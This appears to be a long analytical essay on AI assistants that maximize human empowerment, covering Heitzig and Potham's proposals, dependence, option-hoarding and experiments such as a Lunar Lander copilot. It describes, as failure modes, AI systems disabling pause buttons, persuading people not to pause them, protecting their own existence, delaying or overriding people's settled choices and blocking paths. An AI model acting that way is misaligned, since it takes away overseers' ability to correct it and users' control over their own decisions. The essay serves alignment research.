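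The problem remains if the score is a limit instead of an objective. Heitzig and Potham sketch a system that assists its current principal but may take an action only if people's expected long-term power stays at least as high as if today's level lasted forever. Suppose neither button works and the principal asks the AI to enable the pause button. Enabling it passes this test only if p is no higher than the threshold already calculated. An AI that added 10 bits and expected to spend 1% of its time paused would have to refuse.

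The most direct change is to build the pause button so that the AI can't disable it. The AI would still have a reason to influence how often people press it. With a working button and d = 10, the long-term score is about 3.5 bits higher if people never pause the AI than if they pause it 1% of the time. The AI could gain those bits by working well enough that nobody wanted to pause it or by persuading people that pausing was dangerous, and the score is the same either way. Proposition 10 doesn't address this problem because it treats p as fixed. Carey and Everitt's chatbot, which steered conversations so that nobody asked it to stop, illustrates the second strategy.

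### The authors' defense

Heitzig and Potham argue that the AI resists only when doing so increases total human power as the score measures it. This defense has some force. People already accept machines that are hard to switch off at the wrong moment, and few would want a passenger to be able to stop a plane's engines. If the AI's figures for x, y and p are correct, disabling the button does leave people able to achieve more over time by this measure. Anyone who still objects has to say what is wrong with the measure. One answer is that being able to stop a machine matters for reasons that a count of attainable goals leaves out, such as who has the final say.

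The larger weakness is that the AI estimates these figures itself. People most need an off switch when the AI has misjudged its effect on them, but that misjudgment enters the calculation as a high value of y. If an AI believes that it adds 10 bits but is actually closing off options that its model doesn't represent, it will disable the pause button at the same threshold as an AI that really adds 10 bits. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate world models that lead to wishful thinking, and they call for independent testing of the whole approach. An AI with such a model would overrate its own help, and people who noticed the error would be unable to pause it.

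## Whether power that runs through the AI is the person's own

How much a person loses when an AI stops depends on what they can still do without it, and an empowerment maximizer strongly influences that too. Both measures of power give an outcome the same credit whether the person can reach it alone or only by asking the AI. So the AI can make people dependent on it, even if that isn't its goal, because helping people is often quicker than teaching them.

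### Interpreting or teaching

Suppose someone moves to a country whose language they don't speak. Alone, they can manage only one errand, so they have 0 bits of power. An AI assistant could interpret for them, so they could immediately do any of eight errands (3 bits) for as long as the assistant runs. Or it could spend five weeks teaching them the language, after which they could permanently do four of the errands by themselves (2 bits).

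With the exponents set to 1, the penalty for each week is 1 divided by the number of errands available. Compared with leaving the newcomer at one errand, interpreting saves 7/8 of a unit per week and knowing the language saves 3/4. Write γ for the assistant's weekly discount factor and δ for the chance each week that it stops working permanently. If the assistant can only do one or the other, the total savings are:

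- interpreting: (7/8) / [1 − γ(1 − δ)]
- teaching: (3/4) [γ(1 − δ)]⁵ / (1 − γ)

The fifth power accounts for both the delay and the chance that the assistant breaks down before the lessons end. With γ = 0.99 and an assistant that never fails, interpreting saves 87.5 units and teaching saves 71.3. If the assistant has a 1% chance of failing each week, interpreting saves 44.0 and teaching saves 67.8.

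The table shows how high the failure rate has to be before teaching is the better choice. In the last column, the assistant goes back to interpreting after the lessons, so the newcomer has 3 bits while the assistant runs and 2 bits if it fails.

| Weekly discount factor γ | Failure rate at which teaching wins, if the assistant can only do one | Failure rate at which teaching wins, if it interprets afterward |
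|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | none | none |
| 0.95 | 5.0% | 3.2% |
| 0.99 | 0.24% | 0.065% |
| 0.999 | 0.017% | 0.0006% |

At γ = 0.9, the assistant looks only about ten weeks ahead, and the lessons would take up half of that time. A more patient assistant, with γ = 0.99, teaches even when the failure rate is as low as 0.24% a week. That is about one permanent failure in eight years, which is longer than many software products last. But an assistant that expects never to fail doesn't teach at any discount factor, even if it could interpret afterward, because the lessons would take up five weeks that could be spent helping, to protect against something it thinks won't happen.

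Heitzig and Potham have an intuition that their AI would teach people useful skills, but they also write that reducing dependency on it would take "additional tweaks". The example suggests both claims could be right, because teaching scores well when it adds something the AI can't provide more quickly and badly when it duplicates a service the AI already offers.

### Why dependence makes correction harder

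In the recalculated off-switch model, the interpreter will never disable its pause button if the newcomer has learned the language, because it then adds only 1 bit. If the newcomer hasn't learned the language, the interpreter adds 3 bits and will disable the button if it expects frequent pauses.

Dependence is also a problem with an assistant that never resists shutdown. Suppose the newcomer suspects the interpreter has a fault that would leave them with 0 bits next week, even if they speak the language. If they do speak it, switching the interpreter off leaves them with 2 bits, and under the same penalties they should do so once they think the probability of a fault is above 1/7, or about 14%. If they don't, switching it off leaves them with 0 bits, which is no better than the fault. They then have no reason to switch it off, even if they are almost certain it is faulty, unless the fault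 could do something worse than leave them helpless. The assistant meets the usual conditions for corrigibility because it would shut down immediately if asked, but the newcomer's dependence on it can remove their reason to ask.

### Evidence that unaided ability falls

In the newcomer example, a person either acquires a skill or lacks it. But people can also lose a skill, or never build it, because they let a machine do the work. The evidence for this comes from ordinary chatbots, not AIs trained to maximize human power, so it bears on how dependence arises but not on how such an AI would behave.

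Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomized experiments with 1,222 people in total, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In the second, which is the best controlled, they recruited 667 people online, gave everyone three easy fraction problems without help, and then set eleven more. During those eleven, half of the participants, chosen at random, had GPT-5 in a sidebar. It already had each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The others had a sidebar showing the solutions to the first three problems, which they had already seen. Both sidebars then disappeared, and everyone did three final problems alone.

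Among the 585 people in the analysis, those who had used the AI solved 71% of the final problems, while the control group solved 77%. The difference is small but statistically significant (p = 0.019). The AI group also skipped more problems, 10% against 7%, though that difference could easily be chance. The gap in problems solved was much wider in the first experiment, 57% against 74%, but its rule for excluding people who couldn't do fractions let some of them stay in the AI group because the AI had answered for them. The second experiment fixed this by starting with easy problems. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group solved 76% of the final questions and the control group 89%.

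How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. These two groups of AI users had done about equally well at the start, but they chose how to use the AI, so the difference might reflect how much they cared about the task. Liu and colleagues also review a trial with high-school students in which Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that practicing math with GPT-4 made later unaided work worse, and that a version designed as a tutor did less harm.

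These results show that 15 minutes of convenient answers can leave people slightly worse at working alone a few minutes later. They don't show whether the effect lasts or builds up over months of use, which is what matters for dependence. They also don't distinguish between losing a skill, missing the practice that would have improved it, and losing patience when help disappears. Any of these would widen the gap, in the calculation above, between what people can do with the AI and without it.

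An assistant might also fail to notice the gap. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study using logic puzzles, found that people performed better with AI help than they did afterward without it. Those who had asked for help later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. The participants decided whether to ask, so the help may not have caused the difference. Either way, an AI that judged people's unaided ability by how they worked with its help would tend to underestimate their dependence on it.

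### Dependence across a whole society

Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that something similar could happen to humanity as a whole without any AI trying to seize power. Machines become better or cheaper than people at one role after another, including work, decision making, art and companionship. Each replacement makes sense by itself. But people influence the economy, culture and government partly by taking part in them, so they gradually lose the means to keep those institutions working in their interests. Eventually, a state could run efficiently without depending on its citizens.

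This argument is worrying for an empowerment maximizer because every step could look like an improvement. If an AI runs a town's water supply better than the town's engineers did, the residents have more power in the short term. But they lose the ability to run it themselves, and that ability adds nothing to the AI's score unless the AI expects them to need it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse. Societies also notice problems, argue about them and organize against them, often well before a technology has had its full effect. The town might vote to keep its engineers, for example. This is a good reason to doubt that the slide is inevitable, but it is less reassuring about the later stages, because people who already depend on a system lose more by opposing it. Once the town has gone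 twenty years without engineers, it can't switch the AI off without losing its water supply.

### Making the AI assume that it will fail

Heitzig and Potham propose two remedies in Appendix D of their 2026 paper. The first is to add a rate δ to the AI's world model at which the AI becomes defunct, meaning that it does nothing, either temporarily or for good. They specify that δ should be greater than 1 − γ, which is 1% per step when γ = 0.99. Discounting already makes the AI plan as if the future had a 1% chance of ending at every step, so a higher δ makes it expect to become defunct while later outcomes still carry weight in its planning.

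In the newcomer example, this rule makes the assistant teach at γ = 0.99 and 0.999 and, by a narrow margin, at 0.95. It has no effect at 0.9. The rule also makes shutdown count as a smaller loss. At γ = 0.99 and δ = 1%, losing the AI forever counts as much as losing it for about 50 weeks, instead of 100.

Designers should fix this failure rate instead of letting the AI estimate it, so that the AI can't lower it by keeping spare copies of itself. Otherwise the AI might find keeping copies easier than teaching anyone, and Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to protect its own existence and functionality anyway.

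However, whoever sets the rate has to decide how much help people should give up now in exchange for independence later. If the interpreter would have run forever and can only do one of the two jobs, a 1% rate leaves the newcomer with four errands instead of eight. The rate would also distort other plans. An AI that assumes a 1% weekly chance of failure calculates only a 59% chance of lasting a year, so it might advise against a year-long medical treatment that it could have supported to the end.

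The designers also have to decide whether to model failures as permanent. If the assistant always comes back, and we ignore the time lessons take, teaching beats interpreting only when the assistant is out of service more than one week in seven. Outages matter even less if the newcomer's errands can wait until the assistant returns. So with the same δ, a designer who models failures as short interruptions will get much less teaching than one who models them as permanent.

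The second remedy is for an AI that turns hostile. Heitzig and Potham add a flag to the world model that marks the AI as corrupted, meaning that it tries to minimize human power. The AI becomes permanently corrupted at some positive rate. Modeling this risk should favor skills and equipment that the AI can't take away, because a corrupted interpreter could mistranslate on purpose, whereas a defunct one would only stop interpreting.

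The proposed calculation has a scaling problem, though. It reverses the sign of P, people's combined power, while the AI is corrupted, and reverses the sign of the long-term score L when the AI becomes corrupted. But L is a logarithm of the total penalty, so reversing its sign turns a penalty of 100 into 0.01. With γ = 0.99, a future in which a working AI leaves the newcomer with 0 bits every week has a penalty of 100. The same future under a corrupted AI would have a penalty of 0.01, so the AI would count its own corruption as an improvement and have almost no reason to prepare for it. Reversing the sign of the penalty itself, before taking the logarithm, would give the corrupted future its full weight.

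Even in a corrected version, the designers must choose the rate of corruption, and they have little data to base it on. If they set it very low, the AI will act much as it would without the hedge. If they set it very high, the AI will avoid creating anything powerful that a hostile successor could use, including things that people badly want.

### Findings that only the AI can use

Heitzig and Potham also warn of "inadvertent power seeking", in which the AI gains more power than the people it is helping. Their example is an AI that does research and tells people what it finds. Some findings may make sense only to the AI, so only the AI can use them directly.

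Suppose a research program would raise the number of things a person can achieve from 8 to 16, and the number the AI can achieve from 1,000 to a million. The person would gain 1 bit and the AI about 10. An AI that maximizes the person's empowerment will favor the program, because its score includes the person's gain but not its own. It might even prefer this program to one whose results people could use without the AI, if the other program would let the person achieve only 12 things.

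Heitzig and Potham call it debatable whether this is a problem when people become more powerful too. Bales argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that AI systems can gain power without people losing any, so anyone who predicts human disempowerment must also argue that people will lose power. That is logically correct, and the person in the example does have more options. But 8 of their 16 options now exist only while the AI cooperates, and the person is less able to check the AI's work because they don't understand the findings behind it.

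The hedge that assumes the AI may become defunct lowers the value of findings that only the AI can use, because they become worthless when it stops. But only the corruption hedge counts the AI's extra power against the program, because it makes the AI consider what a hostile version of itself could do with those findings.

### Tools and institutions

One could reply that people have always held power through things outside their own bodies, such as writing, money, courts and power grids. *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) argues that it is "our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems" that include non-biological resources, and that this should change how we see the threats and promises of AI. On this view, it is strange to measure people's power by what they can do without their tools.

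The wheelchair from the first examples supports this view. Its user may be unable to reach either room without it, so their unaided power is 0 bits and all their power runs through a machine. Yet few people would say that this power isn't theirs, or that the designers should have spent the money on making them need the chair less.

So power that runs through a machine can still be the person's own. The wheelchair goes where its user steers, and they can tell when it has gone wrong. It also doesn't plan, so it can't conclude that disabling its brake would give them more power. An AI that arranges a person's options may not follow their direction, may go wrong without their noticing, and may make plans of its own. It may also be able to withdraw the options it provides, and Pettit objects to that ability even if the AI never uses it.

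The comparison with older tools also suggests an alternative to learning to manage unaided. Wheelchair users usually prepare for a breakdown by relying on spare parts, repair shops and other manufacturers, rather than by learning to do without a chair. If the newcomer could replace a failed interpreter within a week, a 1% weekly failure rate would leave them without help only about 1% of the time, far less than the one week in seven that would justify the lessons. Heitzig and Potham's first hedge allows for this, because it is based on what people could do if *this* AI stopped and all their other tools were still available. But a replacement that runs on the same underlying model is likely to share the fault that made the first one fail. The designers would then have to treat the two failures as a single event, and the language lessons would be worth as much as before.

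## Keeping options open or letting people use them

People benefit from power only by using it, whether or not they hold it through an AI, and using it usually closes off options. Someone who buys one of eight houses gives up the other seven. Marriages, careers and long journeys rule out alternatives too. The 2013 introduction *Empowerment* recommends keeping options open only "everything else being equal", and that condition no longer holds once a person has made up their mind. An empowerment maximizer's objective has no such qualification, so it may obstruct people when they try to choose one of their options.

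### Eight options

A person who can take any one of eight options has 3 bits of power. If the choice is permanent, they have 0 bits from then on, because only one outcome remains. Suppose the assistant's score is the discounted sum of the person's bits in every period. If they take an option after n periods, the score is

3(1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, that is 0 bits if they choose now, 28.7 if they choose after ten periods, and 300 if they never choose. Each further period of waiting adds to the total, so never choosing scores highest. Heitzig and Potham's heavier penalty for low power gives the same ranking, with a total penalty of 12.5 for waiting forever and 100 for choosing now.

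Shortening the horizon doesn't reverse this result, but it makes the preference for waiting easier to outweigh. The score so far gives no credit for having what one wanted. Suppose the designers add a single credit of b bits when the person takes an option. The assistant then favors choosing now if b is more than 3/(1 − γ), which is 300 bits at γ = 0.99, 30 at γ = 0.9 and 6 at γ = 0.5. A single credit fits a meal or a holiday, so for these the assistant's preference depends on the discount factor. The owner of a house enjoys it for as long as they go without the alternatives, so a recurring credit fits better. If that credit is c bits in every later period, the assistant favors choosing now whenever c is above 3, whatever the discount factor. The designers then have to specify how many bits a house is worth, and they can't get that number from an assistant that forms no view of what people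 want.

In *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, Catenacci Volpi and Polani studied this trade-off with simulated agents that protect their own options while heading for a goal. On one small grid, the agents had an average of 1.93 bits of empowerment over their next two moves when they ignored the goal, and close to 0 when they pursued it as efficiently as possible. On another grid, the shortest route ran through a narrow tunnel. When the goal had a low weight, the agent stopped at the entrance. With a slightly higher weight, it stopped one cell inside, and it went through only when the weight was much higher. An assistant that made the same trade-off for a person would have a reason to stop them at the entrance.

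The usual argument for keeping options open is that goals change. Catenacci Volpi and Polani tested this by moving the goal to a random place a few steps into each of 10,000 runs. Afterward, agents that had taken a longer, more open route did no worse than agents that had taken the shortest one, and perhaps slightly better. This modestly supports flexibility, but the goal was certain to change, and the comparison leaves out any disadvantage of the longer route before it did. Their agents did better at postponing a choice when waiting had no downside. With two goals to choose from, they followed a route that served both until they had to pick one.

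### How long the assistant would wait

If the assistant keeps all eight options open forever and never lets the person take one, C is 0 for every goal and the person's goal-counting power is as low as possible. This is why the assistant that Heitzig and Potham describe hesitates over an irreversible order but eventually obeys it.

They don't calculate the delay for a case like this one, but it follows from their definitions and depends on two discount factors. The person's discount factor, γ_h, lowers the credit for goals they attain later, and the assistant's, γ_r, lowers the weight of the person's power at later times. Suppose the assistant commits to letting the person choose in k periods. With j periods left, each of the eight goals has C = γ_h^j, so with ζ = 2 and the other exponents set to 1, the penalty for that period is 1/(8γ_h^(2j)). After the choice, the penalty is 1 in every period.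 The table shows the value of k that minimizes the discounted total penalty, where k = 1 means the person can choose immediately.

| Assistant's discount factor γ_r | Best wait if γ_h = 0.99 | Best wait if γ_h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 81 | 9 |
| 0.999 | 100 | 9 |

If a period is a day and both factors are 0.99, someone who has decided which house to buy has to wait nearly twelve weeks. At γ_h = 0.99, the wait never exceeds 103 days, however patient the assistant is, because a longer wait would leave the person with less power at the start than they have after choosing. Without the commitment, an assistant that had 80 days left would prefer to wait 81, and it could go on adding a day every day.

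### Why power might stand in for values

Jacob Cannell defends empowerment by arguing that the conflict between keeping options open and using them mostly disappears over a long enough period. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), the essay behind the exchange about suicide, he relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that people who want very different things all benefit from health, wealth and knowledge. An AI that plans far ahead should therefore start by helping almost anyone in much the same way.

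In the discussion below the essay, Cannell states this as a limit. Let V(w_t) be how much a person values the state of the world at time t, P(w_t) how much power they have in that state, and β the discount factor. For a wide class of value functions V, the plan that maximizes Σ βᵗ P(w_t) approaches the one that maximizes Σ βᵗ V(w_t) as β approaches 1. If so, the assistant can work out a good long-term plan without knowing V. Cannell adds that people's values drift, so errors in a model of those values grow over time, and that the values that differ most from empowerment are the most likely to change.

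If the argument works, it also makes corrigibility less important. Cannell writes that corrigibility is useful only if the system doesn't start with the correct objective, so he sees no need for it if empowerment is a good enough objective. But he mentions the convergence theorems without proving that they cover human values, and he accepts that the limit doesn't hold for some people, such as those who want to die.

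### Savings that nobody spends

Suppose someone has a fund of 100 that grows by 5% a year, and 40 years in which they will be well enough to enjoy spending it. If spending twice as much is always worth twice as much to them, and they don't discount the future, their best plan is to wait 40 years and then spend about 704. This is true whatever they want to buy, so it fits Cannell's argument well. An assistant that maximizes their power would also tell them to save for 40 years. But it would then object to the spending, which was their reason for saving, because a person with 704 in the bank has more options than one who has spent it on paintings.

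This is the hoarding objection. Charlie Steiner, one of the commenters, makes it by comparing a person's changing values to water flowing downhill, and power to the ocean. Too many different values lead to power, just as many rivers lead to the ocean, and water that has reached the ocean keeps no trace of where it started. An AI that only wants someone to be powerful has no interest in what they would do with the power, and it has a reason to oppose their using it, since that might deplete it.

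Cannell concedes that an AI maximizing people's empowerment over a long horizon would favor saving and investing over spending. But he argues that most of the growth in people's power would come from the AI improving its own abilities, so it would ask little of them beyond avoiding waste. People then wouldn't have to earn the savings themselves, but the AI would still object when they spent them.

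Cannell also argues that many things people enjoy, such as social status and play, are empowering. Steiner answers that people pick these things out for other reasons and then notice that they are more empowering than their opposites. A search for whatever gives the *most* power wouldn't have produced the same list. Similarly, good music can be easier to compress than noise, but someone who looked for the most compressible sounds wouldn't end up with good music.

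### Fun and suffering

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects to treating enjoyment as a means to power. He argues that people and animals want to have fun and avoid suffering "as an end in itself", even though evolution may have given people a taste for fun because playful ancestors became more capable. They start playing long before they could know that it will make them more capable. An AI whose only objective is people's power will therefore pursue different things for them than they want for themselves.

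The definition of empowerment supports his claim. A person with 16 options has 4 bits of empowerment whether or not they are in constant pain, as long as the pain doesn't stop them from doing anything, so curing the pain adds no empowerment. A switch that turns the pain on and off would double the number of outcomes and add 1 bit, but it would add the same 1 bit for someone who had never been in pain. Designers who use goal-counting power can list "free of pain" as a goal and leave out "in pain", but choosing which goals to list is a value judgment, as it was with the beatings.

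Cannell agrees that evolution built in many of these drives directly. He also accepts that optimizing only for people's power might eventually remove some human values, though not most, and that it sacrifices short-term utility for long-term utility. Byrnes thinks this sacrifices too much, because the values that differ from empowerment also determine what a powerful civilization would do with its power. He accepts that these values may change, but he wants the changes to develop from what people care about now.

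### The submarine and the tree

Zhao's submarine tourist and tree protester both choose to have fewer options for a while. Cannell treats the submarine trip as an exchange in which the tourist gives up money and gains knowledge and a good story, which is a form of social power. He allows that some spending does sacrifice power for pleasure, such as buying an expensive meal to eat alone at home.

His answer for the tourist works in some versions of the measure. Suppose the tourist has 1,024 options on shore and 4 on the submarine, where they spend one day. If the assistant counts only what they can do that day, the trip loses them 8 bits. Suppose the story later gives them ten extra options, worth about 0.014 bits a day. At γ = 0.99 per day, these gains total 1.4 bits and the assistant opposes the trip. At γ = 0.999, they total 14 bits and it approves. A more patient assistant is therefore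 more permissive when the loss of options is temporary and the benefits come later. Goal-counting power is more permissive still, because the tourist's other goals can wait, as they could during a pause. If γ_h = 0.99, the story's benefits make up for a day's delay in just over two days.

The protester is a harder case, because the protest works only if they can't easily leave. Suppose they have 16 other goals that they could achieve immediately, and that spending a week tied to the tree raises their chance of saving it from 10% to 60%. The delay lowers C for each of the other goals to about 0.93, so their goal-counting power falls from 4.00 to 3.83 bits, and the assistant would rather untie them. If they had only two other goals, their power would rise from 1.01 to 1.07 bits, and the assistant would help tie them to the tree. The more other things a person could do, the less the assistant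 helps them commit to one. A goal-agnostic assistant counts the tree as one goal among 17, even though it matters more to the protester than anything else that week.

### What Cannell's remedies concede

Cannell suggests two remedies. The first is to match the assistant's discount rate to the person's, so that it will give up some later options in return for more now. He warns that doing this too much breaks the convergence, which holds only for very patient planners. Matching the rates also wouldn't stop the hoarding by itself. In the eight-option example, waiting scores higher at every discount factor, because an assistant that counts only options gives no credit for using them, however impatient it is. Cannell also acknowledges that the AI may have an incentive to change the person's discount rate to match its own.

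The second remedy is to learn people's short-term values separately and use empowerment only for the long term. He thinks short-term values are much easier to model, which he says is why the title includes the word "almost". This answers the hoarding objection better because it gives the assistant a reason to let people enjoy things. But it gives up goal-agnosticism for most of people's day-to-day decisions, and someone has to choose where the short term ends. Zhao points out that a cutoff set too early makes the assistant shortsighted, one set too late makes it hoard, and a fixed one causes odd behavior around the boundary.

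Heitzig and Potham leave room for a similar mixture as a compromise, in which the assistant slowly learns which goals are likely. In the eight-option example, with both discount factors at 0.99, this assistant would let the person choose without extra delay only if it was at least 96% sure that they were taking the option they wanted. With γ_h = 0.9, 65% would be enough. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes the same general pattern: the less confident a system is about someone's preferences, the more it should favor keeping their options open. This is sensible for a new assistant that barely knows its user. But it also makes people's freedom to act depend on how well the assistant believes it understands them, and goal-agnosticism was supposed to avoid that kind of estimate.

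### Setting the horizon

For permanent choices, the assistant's discount factor largely determines which of the three kinds of assistant people get. At γ_r = 0, the assistant in the table obeys immediately, even if the person is about to give up seven options they will miss. At γ_r = 0.99, it delays a settled decision for twelve weeks, although the person, the order and the options are the same. Choosing the discount factor is therefore a decision about how paternalistic the assistant should be, though designers may regard it as a technical setting.

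A short horizon doesn't guarantee obedience, as the submarine trip shows. Cannell describes an experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an assistant could help another agent reach a reward at the end of a maze tunnel. The assistant got out of the way when it planned far enough ahead. With a shorter horizon, it blocked the entrance because the tunnel seemed to offer few options. Cannell makes the same point about a simulated lunar lander that an assistant kept hovering. Because fuel was limited, a longer horizon would favor landing. A longer horizon helps in these cases because entering the tunnel or landing leads to more options later, but it doesn't help someone who wants to stay where there are fewer.

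Designers could let each person set the assistant's discount factor. But a patient assistant would use its current discount factor to judge a request to lower it. It would therefore have a reason to discourage the change, which would leave the person free to make permanent choices sooner.

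## What assistants trained to empower people have done

Since 2020, several research groups have trained assistants to raise another agent's empowerment, or something close to it. These assistants have fetched keys, moved blocks, steadied a spacecraft and finished lines of code, but a few have blocked the path they were supposed to clear. Most of the agents they helped were computer programs. Not counting Reddy and colleagues' cursor study, two of these experiments involved real people, 38 in total.

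### Clearing a path

In one of the simplest tests in Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper, a simulated person wants to reach a square on the other side of a locked door. A robot can fetch the key, but it doesn't know what the person wants and treats every open cell as a possible goal. It learned by trial and error in two phases, first building a model of how the person would act for each possible goal, then learning which of its own actions gave the person more goal-counting power (with ζ = 2 and both discount factors at 0.99). In all five training runs, each with a different random seed, the robot picked up the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

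The score explains why the robot steps aside after unlocking the door. If there are 8 cells on each side of the door and we ignore distance, unlocking it raises the person's power from 3 bits to 4, but only if the robot isn't standing in the doorway. This behavior is a good sign for the approach, because nobody told the robot to step aside. But it doesn't help us choose between the three views of what an empowerment maximizer would do, because a correctable robot, an obedient one and one that manages people's options would all open this door.

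In *AvE* ("Assistance via Empowerment"), Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) compared assisting people by empowering them with assisting them by inferring their goals. Their simulated person starts in the middle of a grid, surrounded by four blocks that only the assistant can move. They ran 100 trials with randomly placed goals and counted a trial as a failure if the person hadn't reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

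| What the assistant does | Person reaches the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Raises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every cell in the grid | 50% | 2.3 |

Inferring the goal worked best when the list of candidate goals was short and correct. When the goal-inferring assistant failed, it had moved a block onto the cell the person was trying to reach. The person then waited next to the block, which gave the assistant no new information, so neither made progress. This supports the argument for goal-agnosticism, since the empowerment assistant had no mistaken belief about the goal to act on. The gap between the two assistants was much smaller when the person started in a corner, where the goal-inferring assistant still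 succeeded in at least 90% of trials.

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, tested a helper program on a task that requires continuous help. The helper must stay on a switch to keep a door open. Behind the door is an apple that only the "leader" can collect, and the leader is a program already trained to reach it. The helper is rewarded for how many different states the leader can reach, not for the apple. It learned to stay on the switch when it looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the future. When it looked only a short way ahead and gave the future little weight, it did nothing useful and the leader never got the apple.

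They also tried two larger games. In one, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, and a helper that maximized the leader's choice was about as useful as one that received the leader's own reward. In the other, three helpers that maximized the leader's choice protected it from pursuers better than helpers that shared its reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect they did better because the choice score gave feedback at every step, whereas the leader's reward changed mainly when a pursuer caught the leader. So assistants can be useful to a simulated agent without learning its goal, at least in games where having more room to move helps it win.

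### Estimates that a computer can handle

Calculating empowerment exactly is rarely practical outside small grids. With six actions and 20 time steps, there are about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ action sequences, and calculating channel capacity means finding the best distribution over all of them. Researchers have therefore trained assistants on substitutes, each of which changes what the assistant aims for.

For a spacecraft game, Du and colleagues simulated ten random trajectories from the current state and measured the variance of the final positions. This is fast enough to use while a person is playing, but variance can rank situations differently from empowerment. Two possible positions 10 meters apart have a variance of 25, while four positions 1 meter apart have a variance of only 1.25 but twice the empowerment in bits. Variance also doesn't distinguish a person's influence from noise. A wheelchair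 that takes its user to a random room produces as much variance as one that goes where they steer. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their proxy assumes the noise is the same everywhere.

Franzmeyer and colleagues measured the leader's choice by the entropy of its state a fixed number of steps later. In a deterministic world, this equals the information that the leader's actions carry about that state. Otherwise, it also counts randomness in the world as choice. For their larger games, they simplified the measure to the entropy of the leader's next move. An undecided leader with three equally likely moves then scores 1.58 bits, while one that takes a particular move 98% of the time scores 0.16. A helper trained on this score has a reason to keep the leader in situations where it is undecided. In practice, the score still tracked success. In the apple-collecting game, the leader averaged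 55% of the maximum score and collected 94% of the available reward with a cooperative partner, compared with 19% and 4% with a random one.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, the 2024 paper by Myers and colleagues, takes a different approach called contrastive learning. The system learns two predictors of the future. One sees the current situation, the assistant's action and the person's action, and the other sees everything except the person's action. Each has to pick out the state that really followed from a batch that also contains states from other moments. The difference between their scores estimates

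log₂ [ p(s⁺ | s, a) / p(s⁺ | s) ],

where s is the current state, a is the person's action and s⁺ is a later state. (The paper uses natural logarithms, which only changes the unit.) The assistant receives this quantity as its reward, so it learns to act in ways that make the person's actions matter more.

Suppose someone in the two-room wheelchair example presses each button half the time. Seeing them press "east" raises the probability of the east room from ½ to 1, so the ratio is 2 and the reward is 1 bit. If they go east 98% of the time, the average reward falls to 0.14 bits, because an observer could already guess where they were going. Klyubin's measure is 1 bit in both cases, but the 2024 measure, called effective empowerment, depends on what people actually do. An assistant that maximized it would receive little reward for helping a person with settled habits, and could increase its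 reward by putting them in situations where they act less predictably.

Myers and colleagues also warn that an assistant able to restrict its own observations might exploit the estimate of empowerment. A high score then wouldn't mean that the person had much influence.

Calculating goal-counting power also requires a model of the person, and that model may not be unique. Heitzig and Potham give an example with two states and one goal in which their equations for a person's behavior have three consistent solutions. The person takes the better action 52%, 59% or 72% of the time. The lowest figure is self-fulfilling because someone who expects little from the better action seldom takes it, which keeps its value low. If these figures described a choice between two items, an assistant whose training found the 72% solution would offer both, while one whose training found the 52% solution would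 offer only one.

Newer methods work in richer environments. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate empowerment by the number of skills an agent can carry out from its current state. Their agents learned to build a house in Crafter, a survival game, and the paper also lists gathering resources and staying alive among the effects of maximizing empowerment. These agents were raising their *own* empowerment, not a person's. An assistant could acquire the same tendencies if its training measured its own influence instead of the person's, or mixed the two, as the variance of a jointly steered spacecraft does.

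### Getting in the way

The tunnel experiment that Cannell cites is the clearest case of a helper deciding which options another agent has. Franzmeyer and colleagues moved the apple to the end of a dead-end passage, and one helper, which combined a short look-ahead with a high discount factor, blocked the entrance. The leader had learned to seek the apple, but the helper's score counted only the cells the leader could reach.

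The spacecraft experiment shows something similar with real people. In Lunar Lander, a player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land between two flags, which most people find very hard. Du and colleagues trained a "copilot" that receives the craft's position and speed and the player's last 20 commands, but not the landing site. It passes the player's command through unless it rates that command well below the best available one. Its reward was the game's reward for landing plus a weighted bonus for the variance proxy. So the copilot did not purely maximize empowerment, and most of its incentive to land came from the game's reward.

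They first tested it with simulated pilots. The bonus raised successful landings from 8.5% to 30.7% for a pilot that took the wrong action 30% of the time, but made almost no difference for one that usually repeated its last action (38.4% without the bonus and 37.3% with it).

Twenty people aged 21 to 49 practiced for 25 games, then played 50 with each of two copilots, one trained with an empowerment bonus and one without. Du and colleagues didn't tell them how the copilots differed, and varied the order to limit the effect of practice. Players landed successfully in 33% of games with the empowerment copilot and 17% with the other (p < 0.0001). They also agreed more strongly that the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier, rating it 6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale.

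The answers about control are less clear. Players rated "I had sufficient control" at 4.7 with the empowerment copilot and 3.6 with the other, but this difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions. They also gave the empowerment copilot 4.5 for "often overrode useful controls from me", slightly above the middle of the scale. Their comments suggest that it made the craft more stable but gave them less control over the side thrusters. Most players adapted to this, and many would probably accept the loss of control because they crashed less. Their reports are still evidence that such an assistant does not simply do what people tell it.

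Du and colleagues gave the bonus a weight of 0.001, which had worked best with the simulated pilots. With larger weights, the copilot concentrated on keeping the craft stable. With very large ones, it overrode the pilot and hovered, sometimes preventing a landing. A hovering craft can still go in many directions, which it can't do once it has landed.

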